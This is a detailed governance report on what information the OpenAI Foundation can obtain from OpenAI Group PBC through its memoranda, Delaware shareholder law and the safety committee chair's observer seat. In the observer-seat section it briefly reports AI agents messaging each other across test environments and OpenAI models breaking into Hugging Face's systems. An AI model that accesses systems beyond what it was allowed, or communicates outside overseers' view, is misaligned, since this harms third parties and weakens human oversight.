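# What the OpenAI Foundation is entitled to know about OpenAI: information rights after the October 2025 recapitalization

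## The foundation, the company and the documents that bind them

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that builds and sells ChatGPT and the models behind it. The two took their present form on 28 October 2025, in a transaction the parties call the recapitalization. Before then the nonprofit managed the business directly. Now it owns a minority of the shares, appoints the company's directors and oversees safety and security through a committee of its own board. It needs to know what happens inside the company to do most of this, and its right to that information comes from a handful of documents, several of them unpublished.

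OpenAI started in 2015 solely as a nonprofit. Its founding certificate, which appears in charity-registration papers from OpenAI (2017), set up a "non-stock corporation" (one without shareholders). Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. Because such a corporation has no owners to hold its directors accountable, state attorneys general do so on behalf of its beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware has this role because OpenAI incorporated there, and California has it because the nonprofit operates and holds charitable assets there.

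### From manager to shareholder

From 2019 to 2025 the nonprofit ran the business as a for-profit subsidiary, which was a limited liability company by the end. The *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and former OpenAI staff that opposed the restructuring, calls this "management-level" control. The coalition had also pointed out to the attorneys general in May 2025 that the limited liability company's operating agreement put the charitable mission above everything else. The structure, rather than any quoted term of the agreement, suggests there was little reason to spell out what the nonprofit could see, because whoever manages a business can call for its files and question its staff. A shareholder is not part of management, even if it picks the directors. The foundation can therefore see what Delaware law lets shareholders see, plus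 whatever the October 2025 documents allow it to see.

OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have left the company to run everything, while a separate nonprofit hired its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024. Under pressure from her and from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The two offices then spent months negotiating conditions. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the resulting terms, including the information rights.

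### Two kinds of stock

The foundation's money and its control come from different securities. At closing it held 26% of the company's equity, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

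The foundation's 26% stake has probably shrunk since. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that if all of that was newly issued stock, the foundation's share fell to about 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

The foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, a special class of shares, rather than from that percentage. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or the California memorandum, sets out the terms. While the foundation keeps this stock, its board has the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. "Sole" applies only to appointment. Under the company's certificate of incorporation, as Not For Private Gain reads it, other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.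 At closing, the other shareholders held about 74% of the equity. If votes follow equity, holders of nearly all of that 74% would have had to vote together to remove a director without the foundation.

Class N stock also carries a veto. The company needs the foundation's prior written approval to:

- amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines;
- amend the article of its certificate that states the mission;
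- sell itself or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other stock that votes on directors, with some exceptions for an existing class;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that falls disproportionately on the Class N holder.

None of these six items concerns information. The foundation can replace a board that withholds information from it, but the published description of Class N stock includes no right to demand documents.

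### The mission-only rule

A public benefit corporation is an otherwise ordinary Delaware corporation whose certificate names a public benefit. Its directors must consider that benefit as well as the shareholders' financial interests, and by default they balance the two. OpenAI Group's stated benefit is the same mission as the foundation's, so without further provisions its directors could trade the mission off against returns on any question.

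Paragraph 8 of the California memorandum requires the company's certificate to provide that directors consider only the mission "in respect of safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", and not the shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. The same rule covers the decisions of the foundation's safety committee. Not For Private Gain locates the provision in Article III of the certificate and calls it a critical foundation for the rest, but regrets that it does not explicitly cover matters such as lobbying. It is unclear how far "safety and security" extends, and Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained its reading of the phrase by September 2026.

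The rule governs what directors may consider when they decide a safety question. It does not require anyone to bring them the question or tell the foundation about it. But the rule arguably also covers some decisions about what to tell the foundation. If the company's board had to decide whether to pass on a worrying test result, that choice would itself look like a decision on a safety issue, so the directors could not cite commercial secrecy as a reason to withhold the result. This seems a fair reading of the words, but it is an inference, and neither attorney general has publicly endorsed it.

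### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is the body with the most use for information. OpenAI announced it in May 2024 as an advisory group to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its first members were Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

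The arrangement lasted about four months. After a 90-day review, the committee recommended independent governance for safety and security, and OpenAI adopted the recommendation in its *Update on safety and security practices*. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman had left the committee. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a written resolution dated 15 September 2024 (the 2024 board consent). That authority now includes requiring safeguards and halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

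The committee remained with the foundation after the recapitalization. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, and he is also an observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

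The rest of the committee's membership is only partly confirmed. Inside Philanthropy described D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, as a sitting member in the summer of 2026. Seligman and Nakasone joined in 2024 and were still foundation directors in September 2026, so they are probably still on the committee. All three also sit on the company's board. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* put the foundation's full board at 11 members a year after the deal.

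### The documents

Seven documents define the relationship between foundation and company, or are supposed to.

| Document | Parties | Public? | Information right it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| California memorandum, 27 October 2025 | California attorney general and the foundation | Yes | Observer seat and board materials for the committee's chair; access to research, models and staff |
| Delaware statement, 28 October 2025 | Issued by the Delaware attorney general to the foundation | Yes | Largely the same, in parallel paragraphs |
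| Certificate of incorporation, 28 October 2025 | The company's charter; binds the company, its directors and its shareholders | Yes, filed with Delaware and posted on DocumentCloud | None that published analyses cite; it holds the mission-only rule and the Class N rights |
| 2024 board consent, 15 September 2024 | Resolution of the nonprofit's board | No; the California memorandum quotes one phrase | Authority to oversee and review safety and security practices; any right to particular documents is unknown |
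| Approval contract | The company and the foundation | No | Approval right over safety and security actions; what the committee must receive before it approves is unknown |
| Services agreement | The company and the foundation | No | Access to research, models, tools and employees, free of charge |
| Corporate Governance Guidelines | The company's own rules; amendments need the foundation's approval | No public copy has come to light | Unknown |

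The California and Delaware attorneys general's documents have parallel terms, which Not For Private Gain matches paragraph by paragraph. The observer seat is in paragraph 10 of California's document and paragraph 8 of Delaware's, and the services agreement is in paragraph 13 of California's and paragraph 11 of Delaware's. One difference it records is that only California requires notice before either headquarters leaves the state.

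The company is not a party to the California memorandum. The memorandum defines "the Parties" as the attorney general and OpenAI, Inc., the foundation's legal name, and a deputy general counsel of an OpenAI subsidiary signed it on the nonprofit's behalf. The memorandum is dated 27 October. Delaware approved the company's 30-page certificate at 8:07 the next morning, according to Donovan of the incorporation agency Harvard Business Services, in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. So the memorandum contains the foundation's account of what the company would later be bound to do, and the binding obligations themselves are in the certificate and the contracts.

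The California memorandum names the contracts that were to provide for two of the information routes. Paragraph 9 calls for the approval contract and paragraph 13 for the services agreement. Paragraph 10, on the observer seat, names no contract. The seat may be covered by the Corporate Governance Guidelines, the company's bylaws or the approval contract. The public record does not show which, and the answer affects how easily the company could change the terms.

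California's attorney general is better placed than the public to see some of these documents, but not all. Paragraph 9 entitles the office to a prompt copy of the approval contract and of any material amendment. Paragraph 13 has no equivalent for the services agreement, though the office may have seen a draft during its review. The protection for the 2024 board consent is weaker, requiring the foundation to give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

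### Whether the unpublished documents have surfaced

The trial in *Musk v. Altman* was one obvious opportunity for the missing texts to become public. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought the suit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure. Kolter and Taylor both testified in May 2026, and their testimony is some of the best evidence on how the committee works, but the trial does not seem to have made the documents public. Four months later, Not For Private Gain, which cites the trial transcript repeatedly, still described the services agreement as not public. It was also still asking OpenAI to release the board consent and the contractual language behind the committee's approval right.

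The other occasion was a stock-market listing, because American companies that go public normally have to file their material contracts as public exhibits. OpenAI submitted a registration statement confidentially in June 2026, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026), so no exhibits became public. In September the company ruled out listing that year, as The National reported in *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

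Other companies' filings have revealed little about the foundation's agreements with the company. In a February 2026 securities filing, Amazon disclosed a contract for an investor's purchase of OpenAI Group shares, with Amazon as guarantor. Boardroom Alpha reproduces that contract, but it is separate from the foundation's agreements. Those agreements are most likely to appear in a public registration statement, if the company's lawyers judge them material enough to attach.

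## What an ordinary controlling shareholder may see

Even if its unpublished contracts with the company grant few information rights, the foundation would still have the rights that Delaware law gives every shareholder of a Delaware corporation. A controlling shareholder has the same statutory access to company records as someone who owns a single share. Controlling shareholders who see more usually do so because they negotiated a contract or because the directors they chose keep them informed.

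### Who counts as a controlling shareholder

Delaware's legislature put a definition of "controlling stockholder" into section 144 of its corporation law in March 2025, as part of a package called Senate Bill 21. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a person qualifies, together with any affiliates, by meeting any one of these tests:

- It owns or controls most of the votes in elections for the board, or for directors who together hold most of the board's votes.
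- It has the right, "by contract or otherwise", to get a board majority of its own choosing elected.
- It has power equivalent to a majority owner's, because it holds at least a third of those votes and can also exercise "managerial authority" over the business.

The foundation needs to pass only one of the tests for a controlling shareholder. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, it has the sole power to appoint directors, so it has the right to choose a board majority whatever the size of its stake. It probably also has most of the votes in director elections, because its Class N stock carries the appointment power. The one-third test would be harder to meet, because the foundation no longer manages the business and its 26% stake at closing was too small if votes follow equity.

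Courts had their own test for control long before the statute. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a shareholder typically controls a company if it owns more than half of the voting power or actually controls the company's business affairs. Courts have disagreed about when a minority holder has actual control. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2026) describes a functional school, which weighs many sources of influence, and a formal school, which looks at power over the board and treats a third of the votes as a practical minimum. Troutman's *Controlling Stockholder or Member Status Under Delaware Law* includes an older case with figures close to the foundation's, in which a shareholder held 26%, another holder had more, and the court found that the 26% shareholder did not have control. But that shareholder had a link to only a fifth of the board, whereas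 the foundation appoints all of it. The foundation's power over the board ought to meet the functional school's test, and the formal school's as well if a court measures votes by who elects the directors.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the judges' definition of a controlling stockholder survives alongside the statutory one. A group of law professors thinks it does, a claim that Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) calls "jaw-dropping". The statute's text gives some support to both views. Section 144 provides that nobody counts as a controlling stockholder without meeting its criteria, but it introduces those criteria as definitions "for purposes of this section". The foundation probably qualifies as a controlling stockholder either way.

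Being a controller mostly brings duties and legal exposure. Section 144 shields most transactions between a company and its controller from challenge if an informed committee of disinterested directors approves them, if disinterested shareholders vote for them, or if they are fair. A contract that gives a controller free use of the company's research would seem to fall under this section. The section doesn't entitle a controller to any documents.

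Section 141(a) gives the board the power to manage the company, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, wrote in *West Palm Beach Firefighters Pension* that having a controlling shareholder does not change this. Bell, Kristy and colleagues note in *Open for Business* that the state's Supreme Court has since ruled in that dispute, which concerned the investment bank Moelis, but Section 141(a) still gives management to the board. So a controller cannot order an employee to send it a report, but it can appoint directors who can and who have their own inspection rights.

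### How a books-and-records request works

Section 220 lets any shareholder inspect certain company records. Senate Bill 21 narrowed that right. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) attributes the change to shareholders asking for more and more, and to some courts ordering inspections that came close to the full exchange of documents in a lawsuit.

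The 2025 version is still in force. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld Senate Bill 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway* in February 2026, but the ruling covered sections 1 and 3 of the bill, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026). Nobody in that case challenged section 2, which contains the changes to inspection rights. The legislature amended the corporation law again in the summer of 2026, but Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes to only three sections, none of them the one on inspection rights.

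The shareholder sends a written demand under oath to the company's registered office in Delaware or its principal place of business. A demand sent by a lawyer must come with a power of attorney or similar authorization. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* warns that a procedural mistake can defeat a request whatever its merits.

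The shareholder must act in good faith and have a "proper purpose", which the Delaware Code defines as one "reasonably related to a stockholder's interest as a stockholder". Valuing one's shares and investigating possible mismanagement both qualify. An investigation also requires a "credible basis", a low bar that means some evidence from which a court could infer that wrongdoing may have occurred. A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against Paramount Global and accepted reliable hearsay as evidence and, in exceptional circumstances, events that came after the demand.

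A shareholder's demand must describe its purpose and the records sought with "reasonable particularity", and the records must be "specifically related" to that purpose. The statute defines neither phrase. In *Moran v. UNation, Inc.*, Chancery magistrate Wright (2025) concluded that a demand is particular enough if the company can understand why the shareholder is asking and what kind of documents to look for. Wright kept the older, stricter rule for "specifically related", which requires each category of records to be essential to the purpose.

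The shareholder can see the company's stock ledger and list of shareholders, plus nine kinds of "books and records". For three of the nine, the statute covers only the three years before the demand.

| Record | Look-back period |
|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation, with any agreement it incorporates by reference | None |
| Bylaws, with any agreement they incorporate by reference | Current version only |
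| Minutes of shareholder meetings, and shareholders' written consents | Three years |
| Communications to shareholders generally | Three years |
| Minutes of the board and its committees, and records of their actions | None |
| Materials given to the board or a committee in connection with its actions | None |
| Annual financial statements | Three years |
| Agreements under section 122(18), which can give shareholders certain control rights | None |
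| Directors' and officers' independence questionnaires | None |

A court can still limit how far back the records go where the statute does not. In *Moran*, Wright allowed three years of board minutes because the shareholder's complaints went back to 2023.

Most of the list consists of records of what the board saw and did. It does not include a report that stayed with the engineers who wrote it, however important the report is. The list does include section 122(18) agreements. It is unknown whether the approval contract between OpenAI and the foundation is one, but if it is, any other shareholder with a proper purpose could ask to read it. OpenAI could insist on confidentiality, so the text would not necessarily become public.

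The statute lets the court order records outside the list in two situations. If the company lacks minutes, shareholder consents or annual financial statements, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent", which Wright read to mean documents from which a reasonable person would learn substantially the same things. For any other record, the shareholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the specific record is "necessary and essential" to the shareholder's purpose. Wright read this to require that the record be pivotal to the purpose and its contents unavailable elsewhere.

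If the company refuses a shareholder's demand to inspect its records, or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can sue in the Court of Chancery. It must prove its status as a shareholder, and show that its demand took the correct form and that its purpose is proper. The company may redact whatever does not relate to that purpose and impose reasonable confidentiality terms.

### What courts have ordered since 2025

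*Moran* is the closest of the recent cases to a large shareholder shut out by management. Robert Moran was the largest outside shareholder of UNation, an events platform, and had been its chief executive. He alleged that the chairman had kept him "in the dark" about its finances even while he held that job. After resigning, he had to use section 220 like any other shareholder, despite the size of his stake. He won access to nearly everything he wanted, including tax returns and the records behind the company's valuations. But UNation never sent a lawyer to court, so Wright took his allegations as true. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a company that contested the case would have to hand over.

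Dayforce, a payroll-software company, did contest its shareholders' demand for records. The shareholders wanted to investigate its $12.3 billion sale to funds affiliated with the private equity firm Thoma Bravo, and in particular whether the chief executive had discussed keeping his job before the deal was signed. In *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc*, another magistrate, Mitchell (2026), agreed that they had a proper purpose and a credible basis for suspicion, but refused them the informal messages about the chief executive's future. The formal papers already set out the question, even if they did not settle it, and the shareholders had not proved that they needed the messages.

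They also asked for emails and notes from closed board sessions that had no separate minutes. Mitchell refused, reasoning that a gap in the minutes does not prove that other records exist or that a shareholder needs them. The shareholders did get the financial forecasts that the board had reviewed at four meetings, because those forecasts had informed its consideration of the sale.

The Delaware Court of Chancery gave the shareholder even less in *Mu v. GenScript Corporation* (2026). He asked for bank statements, invoices and records of related-party transactions, but the magistrate ordered nothing beyond what the company had produced voluntarily, most of it just before trial. The magistrate also held that the shareholder's purpose for inspection had become moot because he had filed a full lawsuit in the meantime.

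These are magistrates' reports, which the losing side can challenge before a judge, and there are only a few so far. But both contested cases suggest that a shareholder who asks for little beyond the board's papers may succeed, and that a request for employees' communications with each other will probably fail.

### The statement every shareholder receives

A public benefit corporation owes its shareholders one thing that an ordinary corporation does not. Section 366, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires it to send them a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. The statement must include:

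- the objectives the board has set;
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
- factual information, based on those standards, about whether the company met the objectives;
- an assessment of its success.

OpenAI's statement must therefore address whether the company is advancing its mission. In principle, it could include a good deal about safety. If the board adopted a standard such as the share of serious test findings fixed before release, the company would have to report facts about how it met that standard. But the board picks the standards, and the company assesses its own success. The statute does not require an outside auditor or publication, although the company's certificate or bylaws can require publication, third-party certification or more frequent statements.

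Section 366 gives a controlling shareholder no more than other shareholders get, and it requires a statement only every two years. Counting from the recapitalization, the statute alone would not require a first statement until October 2027. Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's first report since the restructuring was due soon. If that report is the section 366 statement, some other document must set a shorter interval.

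### A request for the safety tests of an unreleased model

Suppose a shareholder appoints the whole board of an AI developer and owns a quarter of its stock, but has no contract giving it information rights. The shareholder learns that the developer has finished testing a new model and plans to release it in six weeks. It wants to see the test results before the release.

It first needs a purpose related to its interest as a shareholder, so general concern for the public might fail. It could say it wants to value its shares, since a dangerous product could destroy much of their worth, or that it is deciding whether to replace the directors, which seems a natural concern for the shareholder who appoints them. If it says it is investigating mismanagement, it needs some evidence, perhaps a credible account from a former employee that managers cut testing short.

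What the shareholder can then get depends mainly on what the board has done. The table below shows how the statute and recent rulings would apply to the documents the shareholder would most likely want. No court has yet ruled on a request of this kind.

| What the shareholder asks for | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Minutes of a board meeting that discussed the tests | Yes, possibly with redactions |
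| A summary of the tests given to directors before they voted on the release | Yes, if it relates to the stated purpose |
| The same summary, if directors heard a briefing but took no action | Uncertain; it may need the "compelling need" showing |
| Full test reports that never left the safety team | Only with a "compelling need" and clear and convincing evidence |
| Messages between researchers about the results | Probably no, judging by *Dayforce* |
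| Use of the model to run its own tests | No; section 220 covers records only |
| Interviews with the people who ran the tests | No, for the same reason |

The shareholder is worst off in a company where managers decide on releases themselves. The board may then have taken no action and received no papers, and its minutes may not mention the model. The shareholder could argue that the full test reports are essential because the board has no papers on the model. This is probably its best argument, but it would have to identify specific reports and prove that it needs them without having seen them.

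OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, so its minutes are the foundation's records, not minutes of the company's board. The more safety review takes place in this committee, the less safety information a section 220 request may obtain from the company's board papers.

Timing is a further problem. Dayforce handed over its first documents 17 days after the first demand and finished about ten weeks later. A cooperative company could therefore supply its board papers before a release six weeks away, provided the board had already met. The disputed records are another matter:

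| Case | First formal demand or lawsuit | Magistrate's final decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moran v. UNation* (uncontested) | Demand, 2 May 2025 | 22 December 2025 | Nearly 8 months |
| *Mu v. GenScript* | Lawsuit, 23 May 2025 | 6 February 2026 | Over 8 months |
| *Pontiac v. Dayforce* | Demand, 30 September 2025 | 6 August 2026 | Over 10 months |

A court can move faster when it sees a reason to, and an imminent release might be a good enough reason. But at the pace of these cases, the model would have been on sale for months before the shareholder saw a contested test report.

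In practice, a controlling shareholder would seldom go to court for information. Directors who know that it can replace them have a strong reason to answer its questions, and if they refuse, it can appoint others who will ask management directly. But replacing a board to get a test report is slow and disruptive, and the shareholder can't threaten to do it unless it knows that something is being withheld.

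### What parent companies write into contracts

Parents of controlled companies therefore tend to settle access in advance. The chipmaker Intel, for example, controls Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology that also has public shareholders. Mobileye (2026) names Intel as the sole beneficial holder of its Class B stock. Mobileye's board still makes its own decisions. When it agreed in January 2026 to buy a robotics company, it acted on the recommendation of four disinterested directors.

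Several contracts govern the two companies' relationship. BamSEC, a database of securities filings, lists a 53-page Master Transaction Agreement and separate agreements on administrative services, employees, taxes, technology and a joint product. A parent usually uses this type of master agreement to specify the financial information it must receive, largely because a parent that includes a subsidiary's results in its own accounts needs the subsidiary's figures on time and in a usable form. The foundation's need is different, because even flawless quarterly accounts can leave it with no knowledge of how OpenAI's next model behaves.

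The Technology and Services Agreement, which Mobileye filed as a public exhibit, comes closer to the kind of access the foundation would want, but its terms on access are loose. Some of its terms cover technology that passes from parent to subsidiary. For instance, Intel may let Mobileye use technology that Intel licenses from others, and Mobileye must then comply with those licenses. Each party grants the other access to its facilities "in its sole discretion", so Mobileye can refuse Intel's request to visit a site without giving a reason.

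## The committee chair's observer seat at the company's board

Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, is an observer on OpenAI Group's board under paragraph 10 of the California Attorney General's memorandum and its Delaware counterpart. A board observer attends the directors' meetings and receives their papers, but is not a director and cannot vote.

The seat should give Kolter a good deal of information without his having to ask. But he only gets what the company's directors get, so the seat is little use if management withholds information from them.

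### The wording of paragraph 10

The observer seat belongs to whoever chairs the committee. Paragraph 10 names Kolter only as the chair at the time of the recapitalization, so a successor would take over the seat. The chair must be a director of the foundation but not of the company. There is no provision for a deputy, so nobody else can claim the seat if the chair misses a meeting.

The chair has "full observation rights to attend all PBC Board and committee meetings". The memorandum doesn't define "full" or say whether he may speak. Startup Company Lawyer (2007) describes some boards where observers join in like any other member and others that expect them to stay silent. Kolter's committee can halt a model's release, so the directors have a good reason to answer his questions even if they expect observers to stay silent.

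The words "committee meetings" extend the right to the committees of the company's own board. Paragraph 16 calls for three, covering audit and risk, compensation, and nominations and governance. The audit and risk committee seems most likely to discuss a security failure, but Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation by September 2026 that any of the three existed.

The chair's right to attend meetings does not cover staff meetings or those of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal OpenAI body that judges whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. A board can also act without meeting, by unanimous written consent, as the nonprofit's board did in September 2024 when it defined the committee's authority. When the company's board does this, the chair has no meeting to attend and depends on his right to papers.

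The committee chair is to receive "all information regularly shared with the PBC Board", plus "any additional information" shared with the board that relates to the safety and security of AI and AGI. Outside safety, his access therefore depends largely on what "regularly" means. It could mean recurring items, such as monthly accounts, or anything that reaches directors in the normal course of their work, including a one-off paper for a scheduled meeting. The narrower meaning seems to fit the text slightly better, because the broader one would leave less need to add safety information separately.

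Safety information doesn't have to be regular. A single alarming email about a model is enough, provided it goes to the board.

The chair may attend committee meetings, but the text on information mentions only the board. If management sends a report only to the audit and risk committee, he can listen to the discussion but may have no right to read the report. Gasaway and Winter (2025), in *The Board Observer*, write that observer contracts typically cover materials for the board and any of its committees, which avoids this problem.

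The Delaware Department of Justice's press release summarized its condition as covering information shared with "PBC directors". A report to a few directors would arguably be covered under that wording, but a press release is weak evidence of what the Delaware statement itself requires.

Paragraph 10 also sets no deadline for sending Kolter his papers. If the company sent them a week after the directors got theirs, it would be hard to show a breach.

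### Information that never reaches the company's board

Paragraph 10 doesn't require management to tell the company's board anything. It also doesn't entitle Kolter to information the directors don't receive, however serious that information is.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, it said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The reasons for the dismissal remain contested. But if the directors were right that they weren't being fully informed, an observer in the same meetings wouldn't have been either.

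Here is how the clause would apply to four documents:

| Document | Is the chair entitled to it under paragraph 10? |
|---|---|
| Routine finance report to the company's board | Yes, because the board receives it regularly |
| One-off memo to the board about an acquisition | Probably not, unless the deal bears on safety or "regularly" has its broader meaning |
| Evaluation report on a new model, sent to the company's directors | Yes, even if the board has never received one before |
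| Incident log that never left a research team | No |

Oddly, the chair can still attend the meeting where the board debates the acquisition memo, so he would hear its substance without having a copy. In practice the company may well send him the same papers as everyone else, since removing an occasional memo is a nuisance and looks unfriendly. The foundation's Class N veto wouldn't get him the memo, because it covers sales of the company's business, not purchases of other businesses.

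The chair gets only the version of the evaluation report that the directors get. If they receive a two-page summary and the full report stays with the safety team, paragraph 10 entitles him only to the summary. He would have to request the rest under the committee's own power to ask for data.

The incident log matters most. In May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents in separate test environments were sending each other messages. About two months later, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Paragraph 10 entitled Kolter to hear about the messages only if someone told the company's directors about them.

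There are ways around this limit. Gasaway and Winter list oversight among the duties of a Delaware director, so the company's directors have a legal reason to insist that management report serious problems to them. Kolter could also ask a director to request the log, and he would be entitled to it once management had shared it with the board. But asking only works if he already suspects there is something to ask for.

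### How an observer differs from a director

The differences below follow Gasaway and Winter's account of Delaware law. The right-hand column shows an observer's position if no contract changes it.

| | Director | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Yes | No |
| Fiduciary duties to the company | Care and loyalty | None |
| Right to company information | Generally unrestricted | None |
| Duty to keep information confidential | Yes, as part of the duty of loyalty | None |
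| Legal advice to the company | Shares the company's attorney–client privilege | Outside the privilege |
| Protection if sued | Indemnity, and courts' deference to good-faith decisions | Neither |

The row on information matters most to the foundation. If Kolter were a company director, he could ask for the incident log and would normally get it. The memorandum bars him from being one, so he has only the rights granted to him in writing.

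The observer seat is a step down from Kolter's earlier position. Before the recapitalization, he was a director of the nonprofit that managed the whole business, and now he is an observer on the company's board. His committee's authority may not have changed much, since Kolter said that the agreements largely confirm the authorities it already had, according to Fortune (2025).

In exchange, Kolter has undivided loyalty. Laster and Zeberkiewicz (2014), writing about directors with ties to large investors, explain that every Delaware director owes duties to the corporation for the benefit of all its stockholders. Such directors must use independent judgment, and their ties to an investor expose them to claims of disloyalty. Kolter avoids this conflict because he owes his duties to the foundation, its mission and the public. The mission-only rule reduces the conflict for the company's directors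 on safety questions, but they still have to decide which questions count as safety questions.

The chair, as an observer rather than a company director, gives up a director's right to information, which is the strongest in Delaware law. This matters little if the committee can get documents directly from the company's staff, but more if it can't.

There is little law to fall back on when an observer's contract is vague. Business Law Today's *Considerations in Drafting Board Observer Arrangements* (2014) found few cases on observers' rights and duties, and the law firm Stradley Ronon advises companies and investors to sign a detailed agreement for the same reason. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the law making directors and people with similar functions liable for false statements in a stock-market listing did not cover observers. The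 observers had no vote and owed shareholders no fiduciary duty, and shareholders could not vote them out. All of this seems true of Kolter, so he would probably have the same protection if OpenAI listed its shares.

If OpenAI went public, the committee chair's observer seat would be unusual. In a January 2024 survey by the National Venture Capital Association, 82% of venture funds reported using board observers, but Gasaway and Winter call them "exceedingly rare" at public companies, whose investors can read regular published accounts. OpenAI's published accounts would contain little about an unreleased model, so the foundation would still need the seat.

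The seat could keep the foundation from selling listed shares to pay for its grants. An investor cannot trade while its observer holds important unpublished information, and Gasaway and Winter suggest that an observer stop attending if the investor wants to be free to trade. This restriction would be a poor reason for Kolter to stay away, because most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and would have the same information.

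### Whether the company can exclude the chair

Most observer contracts let the company ask the observer to leave a meeting, usually so that the board can discuss legal advice. Attorney–client privilege lets the company keep its lawyers' advice from opponents in court. Observers do not share this privilege as directors do, so giving them the advice would usually destroy the privilege. Contracts also often let the company withhold trade secrets, particularly if the observer's employer might compete with it.

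Contracts vary widely in how far they let a company exclude a board observer. Law Insider's *Common use of Observer Rights Clause in Contracts* reproduces one clause that lets a company exclude an investor's observer if its lawyers advise that this is necessary to protect privilege or highly confidential information, and that makes the board's decision on what counts final. Another clause, from an agreement involving the cable company Altice USA, limits the exclusion to the part of the meeting or document that requires it. That agreement also keeps observers out of closed sessions of independent directors if they would not pass the stock exchange's independence test. A third clause in the collection requires the company to tell the observer promptly that it has withheld something and to describe it in general terms.

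Paragraph 10 contains no exclusions. On the public text, the company may not shut the chair out of a meeting or withhold a paper he is otherwise entitled to, even if it is privileged. The words "full" and "all" make it hard to read an exception into the paragraph. The drafters wrote limits into other paragraphs when they wanted them. Paragraph 13, on access to research, requires arrangements that preserve the value of the intellectual property, and paragraph 7 leaves details of the foundation's veto to "definitive documents". Under paragraph 25, no other understanding between the attorney general and the foundation on the same subject is binding, so OpenAI could not easily argue that everyone had assumed the usual exclusions would apply.

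The unpublished documents may still contain an exclusion. If the company's bylaws or governance guidelines exclude observers from privileged advice, its lawyers would presumably follow them, and California would have to decide whether to object. OpenAI could reasonably argue that "observation rights" is a familiar term and that companies rarely agree to give up privilege by implication. But OpenAI might not need to exclude Kolter, because it and the foundation could claim a common legal interest in the advice, in which case his presence might not waive the privilege.

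This matters because lawyers are likely to be in the room when something has gone badly wrong. Hugging Face reported the July 2026 breach to law enforcement. A board discussing an event like that would want legal advice on what to disclose and whom it might have to compensate, and much of the discussion could be privileged. A standard exclusion would then keep the chair out of some of the meetings that matter most to his committee. A duty to tell him what he had missed would let him follow up by other means, but paragraph 10 doesn't include one.

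### Microsoft's former seat

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, held a non-voting observer seat on the nonprofit's board for about eight months. It obtained the seat after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, which had taken it by surprise, and gave it up in July 2024.

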